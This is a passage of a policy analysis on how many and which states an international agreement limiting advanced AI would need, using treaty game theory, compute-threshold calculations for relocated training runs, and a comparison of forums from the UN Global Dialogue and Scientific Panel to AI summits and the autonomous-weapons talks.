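The UN's talks on computer security support only part of this. As The Indian Express column recounts, a Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2004 and spent a decade establishing that international law applies to cyberspace. It agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015. In 2017 it deadlocked, despite having only 25 members, because the great powers disagreed over self-defence and the laws of war. The General Assembly then created a working group open to every state, alongside a new expert group, and in 2021 both reaffirmed the same 11 norms. Open membership did not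 prevent the working group from reaching agreement, but neither it nor the expert groups produced anything binding.

Even Scher and colleagues think an agreement needs more than two states. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their draft agreement therefore gives control to two states but applies to everyone. They expect nearly all other governments to join, some of them under pressure, and would use export controls and sanctions against those that refuse. If these failed, members could disrupt the work by other means. An agreement controlled by two states would still need wide participation, though it puts off the question of who decides.

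### Why states stay out

The main objection to a small agreement is that AI development can move to countries outside it. Chesterman expects companies to look for more permissive jurisdictions. Economists call a similar effect in climate policy leakage. When some countries restrict emissions, carbon-intensive industry gains an advantage in the others, and emissions rise there. AI development can move more easily than steelmaking. Engineers can rent chips in another country remotely, and anyone can copy an open-weight model because its developer has published the trained parameters. Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

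A government might also stay out because it benefits from other countries' restraint anyway. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce, which therefore last only while each member prefers to stay. *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty* (Boucher and Bramoullé, 2010) sets out a simple version in which all countries are alike. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose the action that is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself.

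Suppose that a state loses 10 units of benefit by holding back, for example by not training the largest systems, and that its restraint gives every state 3 units, including itself. A state acting alone would end up 7 units worse off, so none does. In an agreement among three states, each member would gain 9 units, which is still less than the 10 it loses, so they do not hold back either. With four members, each gains 12, and restraint becomes worthwhile.

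| Members | What each member gets | What each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, because they do not hold back | 0 |
| 4 | 4 × 3 − 10 = 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 | 15 |

A group of four is stable because if one member left, the other three would give up restraint and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. A group of five is not stable, because the remaining four would continue their restraint if one member left, and the leaver's payoff would rise from 5 to 12. In general, if one state's restraint costs it *c* and gives every state *b*, the stable number of members lies between *c/b* and *c/b* + 1, here between 3.3 and 4.3.

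The number of states in the world does not affect the size of the stable treaty. With 100 states, the treaty would still have four members, which would gain 2 each, while the other 96 states would gain 12 each. If all 100 held back, every state would gain 290. The stable treaty would therefore achieve 4 per cent of the total possible gain.

Members can change this result by offering something that outsiders cannot have. Joining leaves a state 7 worse off, even after counting its own share of the benefit. If membership brings an advantage worth more than 7, a state does better by joining whatever the others do, and full membership is stable. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) examines free trade among members, with tariffs against outsiders, as one such advantage. Its value depends on how many others have joined, which can create a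 tipping point. For example, if each fellow member added 0.1 to the advantage, a state would gain by joining only once more than 70 others had joined.

Barrett and Dannenberg also had people play the game in a laboratory, where the players voted on whether to link trade to the shared benefit. In some groups a single vote imposed the link on everyone, while in others the link required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Groups with the single-vote rule tried the link more often but coordinated less reliably. The majority rule produced better results overall, especially when the gains from trade were relatively low.

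The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, resembles the successful version of this game. It bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members, and it took effect only after enough states had ratified. Since 1990 it has also compensated developing countries for the cost of complying, and by July 2007 richer countries had paid $2.27 billion into its fund. According to Barrett, its members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. He doubts that such threats would work as well everywhere, because more severe threats are less credible and states that think an agreement unfair may retaliate. An AI agreement could offer members access to chips or advanced models, but Barrett's warning would apply to a threat to withhold that access.

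### Where AI differs

In the model, countries are alike and each one's restraint adds the same amount, but real states differ enormously in what they can do with AI. Restraint today would remove a large part of the danger if it came from the United States and almost none if it came from Barbados. One capable defector could also undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, because a single dangerous system might be enough to cause the disaster.

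A different example fits that danger better. Suppose that only six states can build such a system, and that each loses 10 by holding back but gains 18 only if all six do so. When all six hold back, each is 8 better off. A state that left would avoid losing 10 but give up the gain of 18, so none wants to leave. But if one state is already racing, the others would each lose 10 by holding back and gain nothing, so a race among all six is also stable. Free riding is no longer the main problem. A government that merely suspects another of racing will refuse to hold back, so verification matters more than rewards.

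A government would leave even this agreement, whatever the inspectors found, if it expected to win a prize worth more than 8 by building first. Much of the argument for a US-China agreement therefore depends on whether each government believes it could control what it built. A government that thinks even the winner of the race would lose control would see no prize in building first.

Uncertainty about the danger may also affect how many states join. Boucher and Bramoullé added uncertainty to the model with identical countries, assuming that governments dislike risk. When countries were trying to reduce a shared harm, such as pollution, uncertainty tended to make members do more but reduced the number of countries that joined. Pollution from outsiders exposed members to risk, so smaller groups found it worthwhile to act, and other countries could leave the work to them. Limits on dangerous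 AI resemble this case. If the result carries over, a shared scientific assessment of the risks could bring more states into an agreement as well as improve its text.

### A training run that moves abroad

A simple calculation shows how much could happen in one country outside an agreement. Suppose that a company installs 100,000 chips there, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the company gets 40 per cent of their full speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds:

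100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets far lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The table compares the site with these limits, thresholds in two existing laws, and some AI models from 2025.

| Point of comparison | Operations | Time the site would need |
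|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 10²² | 4 minutes |
| MIRI draft: ban begins | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 28 hours |
| gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 35 hours |
| EU AI Act: law presumes systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| California's 2025 law: definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 29 days |
| Grok 4, an xAI model, by outside estimates | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days |

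The European and Californian figures trigger duties for developers but do not ban anything. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes common licensing standards for higher-risk systems, a joint international laboratory for very high-risk ones, and a ban on those that pose an extreme risk to humanity.

In 90 days, the relocated site could carry out a training run using about 300 times the computing power that MIRI's proposed ban allows, but less than Grok 4 is estimated to have used. Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, but those for the leading models of late 2026 are probably larger than Grok 4's. The site would therefore be unlikely to overtake companies that were still advancing quickly at home, though it could matter a great deal if those companies had stopped.

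The price of such a site limits how many countries could host one. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost some $3 billion before the buildings and power supply. Few governments could pay that, though a foreign company might do so for them. But about 320 chips running at the same speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and they would cost some $10 million. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that, so an agreement with a lower limit has to include more countries.

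The number of countries an agreement needs also grows with time. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a developer would need one twenty-seventh as much computation, and a dozen chips could do the work of 320. This is one reason the draft agreement would restrict some AI research as well as training. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

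Supporters of a small group can answer that the group needs to control only the supply of chips. A few companies, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, make the most advanced chips or the equipment for producing them. Their governments could refuse to supply countries outside the agreement. Taiwan is not a UN member and cannot normally join UN treaties, so a text open to every UN member could still leave out the most important manufacturer. Export controls would do less about the chips that other countries already have. The draft relies on intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers to find those chips. It then relies on inspectors with continuing physical access, who need the host government's permission unless members are willing to use force.

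### Who has the compute

Few countries could host a very large training run today. Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster, reported in October 2026 that Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people but an estimated 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, while the United States has nearly 45 per cent of that capacity. These figures include centres that store files and run websites, so they probably understate how concentrated AI compute is. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample and China about 15 per cent. The sample covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total and probably missed secret sites.

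Planned sites could spread compute more widely, though mainly to a few countries with money, power or large markets. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and American partners announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with an eventual capacity of five gigawatts. In October 2025 Google announced a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, India, with an initial capacity of about one gigawatt. The 100,000 chips in the example would draw roughly 150 megawatts, so either site could hold several times as many. Announced capacity is often built late or not at all, and President Trump's penalties for building abroad could stop some American projects.

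On effectiveness alone, the case for including a state is much stronger for some than for others. The United Arab Emirates and India could soon host training runs large enough to matter, while most African and Caribbean states are years away from being able to host one of 10²⁶ operations. An agreement aimed only at runs of that size might cover nearly every plausible site with one or two dozen members. An agreement that adopted MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would need most of the world's states as members, or very strong control over chips.

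### Whether broader treaties are shallower

Adding members might weaken the rules, because a text that everyone can accept has to suit the most reluctant state. If so, an agreement that expanded to cover every possible host state could lose the strict limits that made it worth having.

The research offers several ways around this trade-off. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that if the keenest states start an agreement and admit others gradually, they can reach deeper cooperation than if everyone had negotiated together at the start. The paper tests this against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The sample is small, and because founders do not choose their methods at random, the states that start small may simply be the ones that already agree.

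In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth exists in first agreements among several states, whose preferences differ more in large groups, but not in follow-up agreements.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments to an assumption in earlier work that every member must adopt the same level of policy. In his bargaining model, members could adopt different levels, and the trade-off disappeared for a broad class of problems. An AI treaty could let some duties vary by member. The United States might pay for inspections, Kenya might report large purchases of chips, and a state with no large data centres might promise only to notify others before it approved one.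 Gilligan's solution fits reporting and finance better than a ceiling on training, because the state with the highest ceiling would attract the training runs that others had banned.

Depth also has several parts, which *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examines separately for environmental treaties. It finds that states were less likely to join when obligations were more specific and more likely to join when a treaty offered assistance, but that monitoring and enforcement did not reduce participation. The monitoring result is encouraging for an AI agreement that relies on inspections, though AI inspectors would usually see more that governments consider vital to their security than environmental inspectors do.

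These studies give little reason to assume that every new member must weaken the rules. They offer better support for starting an agreement among states that want strict limits and admitting others later. None of them examined AI, where the two states that matter most may not be the ones that most want strict limits.

### Starting small and widening

A common device is a participation threshold, a minimum number of members below which the treaty lapses. Suppose the threshold in the earlier example is ten. Each of the ten members gets 20 and would get nothing if its departure ended the treaty, so ten members can be stable where only four were before. But the other nine would still get 17 each if they continued without the state that left, so a state may leave in the hope that they will ignore the threshold. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international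 environmental treaties*, modelled why states that could gain by free riding accept such a rule in advance, and found that it can sustain a group of some but not all states.

An AI agreement would have to require ratification by particular states, as well as by a minimum number, before it took effect. If fifty states ratified it but the United States and China did not, it would not cover most frontier development. But any state named in the requirement could block the agreement by not ratifying it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

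*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting each summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 into two tracks. Track 1 would be a core group that deals with the governance of advanced AI, with membership based on criteria such as AI capability, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. The proposed members are Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Leading AI companies could be observers. In Track 2, a wider group invited by the host and a committee of Track 1 members would discuss how advanced AI could serve the public interest.

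The list includes six Asian states but none from Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all taken part in the ministerial day at Bletchley, so the proposal would have given them a smaller role in discussions of safety. Track 1 would choose the hosts and set its own agenda, and the proposal recommends concentrating political declarations there. A country in Track 2 could still influence how people use AI, but would have little say over which systems companies may build. Velasco and colleagues propose reviewing the criteria periodically, which would give excluded states a chance to join. The relocation case is a reason to add a criterion for countries that host large data centres or are about to, even if they have no frontier developer of their own.

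Other designs offer late joiners different terms:

| Design | Who starts | What a later member gains | What the founders have already settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track summit, from Velasco and colleagues | Fifteen countries and the European Union | A place in Track 2 by invitation, or in Track 1 if it meets the criteria | The criteria and the safety agenda |
| Convention with protocols, from *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | A broad convention, with a core group for the safety protocol | A part in later protocols, for example on access and benefit-sharing | The tiers of risk and the bodies that apply them |
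| Two-state council, from Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses; a council seat if it has enough leverage | The compute limits and the power to amend them |
| Agreement among middle powers, from The Indian Express | States other than the two leaders | For the United States and China, a working system to join | Definitions and procedures for testing and reporting |

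In the last design, the most powerful states would join last, which reverses the usual order. It would give India, Kenya or Brazil more influence over the text than a two-state council would, but it would restrain few frontier training runs until at least one of the leading states joined. Before then, it could still build a reporting system and train inspectors, both of which would be useful to a stricter agreement later.

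MIRI's draft also has a staged version, which begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions as political support grows. This would give other governments time to develop expertise before the strictest rules took effect, but it would also give companies time to buy chips and build sites outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that delay allows hardware to spread and makes it harder to track.

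An agreement that starts with few states can still grow large. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a group that grows this way over time, and contrasts narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that do not. But the method that Downs and colleagues describe produces deep cooperation because the founders set strict terms before more reluctant states join. A government that controls a promising data-centre site therefore has more bargaining power before the founders write the hosting rules than after other countries have accepted them.

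## Choosing where to negotiate

A government that wants to influence an agreement before the founders settle its terms must decide where to send its few diplomats. Some forums could produce a treaty mandate, and others could supply the evidence and definitions that a treaty would use. The table compares nine forums.

| Forum | Who belongs | How it decides | Can it bind states? | The United States and China | What a small delegation can do |
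|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | By vote when members disagree | Seldom, but it can open treaty negotiations | Both are members | Propose a resolution and cast an equal vote |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society in the room | Co-chairs write a summary; governments will seek an agreed text in 2027 | No | Both may attend; Washington rejects UN control of AI | Submit wording, speak, help run a session |
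| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | The experts set their own procedures | No | Experts from both; Washington voted against the membership | Send evidence and question the co-chairs |
| AI summits | Countries the host invites | The host drafts; each country signs or declines | No | Both signed in New Delhi | Approach the host early, join a working group |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members | Technical agreement among institutes | No | The United States only | Join tests, if it has an institute |
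| BRICS | Eleven large developing economies | Consensus | No | China only | Little without membership |
| China's proposed AI organisation | States that accept China's invitation | As its founding text provides | As its founding text provides | China leads it | Bargain over terms before joining |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that negotiated it, and others by invitation | By its parties | Yes | The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified | Seek an invitation |
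| Weapons convention that covers autonomous weapons | 128 parties | Consensus | Yes, through protocols | Both are parties | Join a coalition, or block one |

No forum does well on every criterion. The forums with the widest membership cannot make binding agreements. Two forums can, but one leaves out most global-majority countries and the other lets any member block the work.

### The UN Global Dialogue

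The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Dialogue meets for up to two days each year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

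Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The law blog EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the number at nearly 170. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from outside government attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

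The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in compute, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit.
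- Human rights, and the protection of children above all, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these deals with limits on the most capable systems. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) quotes the co-chairs as also recording continuing disagreement about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire). The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! thought access to technology was the theme most likely to yield real commitments. A government will therefore find allies in the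 Dialogue far more easily if it wants compute and training than if it wants a ceiling on training runs.

The second session, in New York in May 2027, offers more to negotiate. Under Resolution 79/325, the session's co-chairs must consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". That text will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The review is due in September 2027, and the General Assembly may then change the terms of the Dialogue and the Panel.

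The wording of the common understandings could matter for years, as the phrase "full life cycle" has in the plastics talks. If they named incident reporting or capability thresholds as a priority, a later resolution could cite them in proposing a treaty mandate. If they covered only access and skills, opponents of a treaty could say that governments had already considered the matter and chosen other priorities.

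The new co-chairs are Mutryce Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with fewer than 60,000 people, and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Williams can influence the draft more than most large delegations can, although she needs their agreement to it. Other countries can seek smaller roles. Before the Geneva session, for example, the United Nations invited senior representatives to apply to co-chair thematic discussions.

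Resolution 79/325 confines the Dialogue and the Panel to non-military uses, which seriously limits the Dialogue as a place to negotiate on advanced AI. Governments could discuss testing and incident reports there, but they could hardly settle what inspectors may see at a site that also does military work.

Global-majority states need not wait for the review before trying another forum. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that any member state may propose a General Assembly resolution at any time. The United States and China have both done so on AI. Oweke also thought it would be extremely hard to persuade the United States to give the UN more than a convening role.

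### The Scientific Panel

The Panel's reports could determine which risks negotiators take seriously, although the Panel itself does not negotiate. Its rules make it hard for one country to dominate. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend 40 people for a three-year term, considering geography, gender and levels of technological development. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Over 2,600 people applied.

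The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have stopped the Panel from forming. The Assembly decided by vote instead, so the Panel held its first meeting within three weeks and elected Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada as co-chairs.

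Global-majority members of the UN's scientific panel on AI include nationals of Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel's balance also depends on where members work, and Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

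Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in the administration of the UN's AI panel and a larger part in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments help to set the questions and approve the summaries. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, while the AI panel must report annually. Speed is valuable in a field that changes this quickly, but governments can more easily disown a report they never approved.

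The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will issue its first comprehensive one in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). It also publishes shorter thematic briefs, which go through less review. One stresses the value of testing models in local languages. In connection with the Barbados summit in November, Panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said that models did markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit"*. A ministry without a laboratory could contribute by collecting examples of models failing in its citizens' languages and sending them to the Panel. It can also question the co-chairs, who brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

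A further proposal came from the Barbados summit, where Secretary-General Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill, his technology envoy, had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he described it as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. Gill cited World Bank figures that show the need for this. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

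Participants in Barbados also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries to share. Berliner Zeitung found no firm funding in the final declaration and no sign that Washington or Beijing had endorsed it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework. A government that needs testing methods has good reason to join the work but should not expect it to limit frontier developers soon.

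### Summits and safety institutes

The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park held its first meeting in a developing country in February 2026, in New Delhi. By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration, according to the South Centre, compared with about 60 in Paris the year before. The United States and China both signed, so the summits are one of the few places where the two leading AI powers and most of the global majority have recently agreed to the same text.

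They could do so partly because the text required little. Safety, under the heading "secure and trusted AI", was one of seven themes, alongside economic growth, skills, science and access to AI resources. AI companies made two separate voluntary promises, neither of which restricts what they may build. They promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and settings. The second promise is useful to countries whose languages developers have neglected, especially if researchers from those countries help design the tests.

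Summit hosts have unusual power because they choose the guests, set the theme and usually write the first draft. India used that power to put development at the centre of its summit. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, seven weeks after the Dialogue meets in New York. A small foreign ministry has its best chance of influencing the summit while Swiss officials are still deciding on the working groups and the guest list, because by the time it opens, most countries can only sign or decline.

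AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, have their own network. It took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African country among them, and they did not include China or any Latin American country.

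A treaty that applied above a capability threshold would depend on the network's technical work. Someone would have to decide which test shows that a model can help make a biological weapon, and what score is too high. Institutes that have already run such tests together would probably supply the answer. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, so a member with a small institute can affect the choice of tests.

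Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes with the UN Panel to develop a more global understanding of what to measure and how (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). This could let countries without an institute comment on the tests before a treaty relied on them.

### BRICS, China's proposal and the Council of Europe

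BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and now also includes Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. At its September 2026 summit in New Delhi, leaders called for wider access to AI resources and stronger safeguards. South African President Cyril Ramaphosa proposed that the group establish an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, ITWeb reports.

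A BRICS body that tests AI models could complement the UN Panel, which reviews existing research and has no mandate to test models. It could start with Chinese open-weight models. Testing the leading American systems would be harder, since US companies would have little reason to give special access to a body that includes China and Russia. The body would also need rules to stop members from suppressing poor results for their own companies.

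In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and presented it as a way to share AI more widely. Membership might help a developing country obtain models, training and compute. Before the country joins, its lawyers should check who sets the budget, who appoints the head, and whether members can criticise a Chinese company's safety record. They should also check whether membership would restrict the country's use of American technology, or lead Washington to restrict its access.

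Unlike these initiatives, the Council of Europe's convention can already bind states. A country that did not help negotiate it can join only if the Council's Committee of Ministers invites it, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. After joining, the country would have a seat in the conference that reviews how the convention works. Joining could strengthen a country's human rights protections. However, the convention exempts activities that protect national security, and it would be a poor starting point for limits on frontier training.

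### Consensus in the autonomous-weapons talks

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, show how much a decision rule can matter. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus.

*Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70 states declared themselves ready to start negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons that November. Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines were among six governments that co-sponsored a meeting in New York to build support. Brazil, Mexico and Panama then joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in formally proposing negotiations.

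The proposal failed at the November conference in Geneva. Countries agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Activists noted that most countries favoured working toward a treaty and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger terms. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but accepted that others might see it less favourably.

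Under the two-thirds rule in the Vienna Convention, 70 votes would have been enough to adopt the proposal unless more than 35 states had voted against it. Under consensus, any one party could block it by refusing to agree.

The consensus rule kept the main military powers in the talks, and a text they accept is more likely to change what their armies do. It also protects small states in principle, since a party such as Jamaica could block a decision as easily as Russia could. In practice, a small state that blocks alone may face pressure over aid, trade or security that a great power could more easily ignore. The rule therefore tends to favour states that like things as they are and can withstand pressure, which on autonomous weapons are mainly the states developing them.

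### Two ways round a veto

The most direct alternative is a mandate from the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, require a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, and most others require a simple majority. If all 193 members voted, two-thirds would be 129. The Group of 77 and China has 134 members, including Palestine, which has no vote, and China, which does not count itself a member. The other 132 could pass a resolution on their own if they stayed united, but they seldom are on AI.

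States have used the General Assembly to get around a blocked consensus before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, so a state may accept a text later even if it did not support its adoption. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it.

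Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may have the votes to do the same. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on these weapons in New York. A vote for consultations commits a government to much less than a vote for treaty negotiations, so fewer governments would probably support a negotiating mandate.

States can also negotiate outside the UN. In October 1996, after consensus talks had produced only weak limits on landmines, Canada invited governments to return the next year and sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, fourteen months after Canada's invitation. The United States had asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it could not get them.

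Such a process needs a sponsor to pay for conferences and a group of states that already agree on the aim. The organisers can restrict full participation to states that accept that aim. This speeds up drafting but leaves the states most likely to refuse without representation in the talks.

### The price of leaving the major powers out

Most of the world's states joined the landmine treaty and destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, so it saved lives even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all withdrawn since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they feared a neighbour that the treaty didn't bind. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which came from a General Assembly mandate, has even less direct effect on the weapons themselves, because none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

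Advanced AI resembles the nuclear case more than the landmine case. Each state that gives up landmines removes some danger, whatever the others do, but most states have no frontier training to give up. A treaty without the United States and China could not limit what companies train in those two countries. It could still set conditions for importing models, hosting data centres and reporting incidents, and these would affect companies that wanted to operate in its members' markets.

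Supporters of a majority process reply that waiting for the major powers lets those powers control the timetable, as the autonomous-weapons talks show. They add that a treaty can change what countries outside it consider acceptable. Both points have force. The landmine ban gives some support to the second, since the legal trade in landmines nearly ended even though several producers stayed outside the ban. But stigma works best against weapons of limited military value, and governments that expect advanced AI to decide economic and military power will be much harder to shame.

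Negotiations on advanced AI would be better if they combined consensus with majority voting. For the treaty on marine life in the high seas, the General Assembly told negotiators to exhaust every effort to reach consensus and allowed a two-thirds vote if they failed. They adopted the text by consensus in June 2023. Under this rule, reluctant states have a reason to bargain because they could be outvoted, and the majority has a reason to accommodate states whose participation it needs because it must first seek consensus. The General Assembly would have to write the rule into the mandate, because states that benefit from a veto will not readily give it up once talks begin.

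Adopting a treaty by vote would not force Washington or Beijing to join it. For limits on frontier training, global-majority governments would do well to use the prospect of a vote as leverage before calling one. They have less reason to wait on incident reporting, shared testing or compute for poorer countries, where a treaty could be useful before the two powers joined.

### Using several forums at once

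No single forum combines the General Assembly's votes, the institutes' expertise and the summits' access to companies, so most governments will want to use more than one. A failure in one forum also matters less if work continues in another. The landmine and arms-trade campaigns succeeded because their supporters could move to another forum when consensus failed, and an opponent may compromise sooner if it knows that supporters can do this.

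Ideas also move between forums. A government could test an incident-reporting form with its neighbours, ask the Panel to examine the results and then propose the form in the Dialogue. States have already built support for AI safety through leaders' declarations outside any standing forum. One of these is the Call for Control, which 32 states had signed by 20 November, according to Global Issues. Such texts are quick to produce, and negotiators can borrow from them later.

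Using several forums favours governments that can staff them. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that powerful states benefit from fragmented international law because they can choose whichever forum suits them and leave when it no longer does. The same problem appears in AI governance, where frameworks have multiplied but only a few states take part continuously in the most significant ones, according to Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The South Centre says overlapping agendas and competing approaches have led to outcomes that sometimes push developing countries' priorities aside.

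Resolution 79/325 gives an idea of how much staff time a negotiation takes. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists three consultations with member states and five readings of the draft between 17 January and 12 May 2025. The Assembly adopted the four-page resolution on 26 August, more than seven months after the first consultation. If each of the eight meetings took a diplomat one day to attend and three to prepare, consult the capital and report back, the total would be 32 working days, or about a seventh of a 220-day working year, without counting informal bargaining between meetings. Three such negotiations would take nearly half the year, and many small missions have one person for all economic and digital questions.

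Travel adds to the cost. The resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to help delegates from developing countries attend the Dialogue, but contributions are voluntary. A delegation that learns a month before a meeting whether its travel is funded cannot plan a negotiating strategy that depends on attending.

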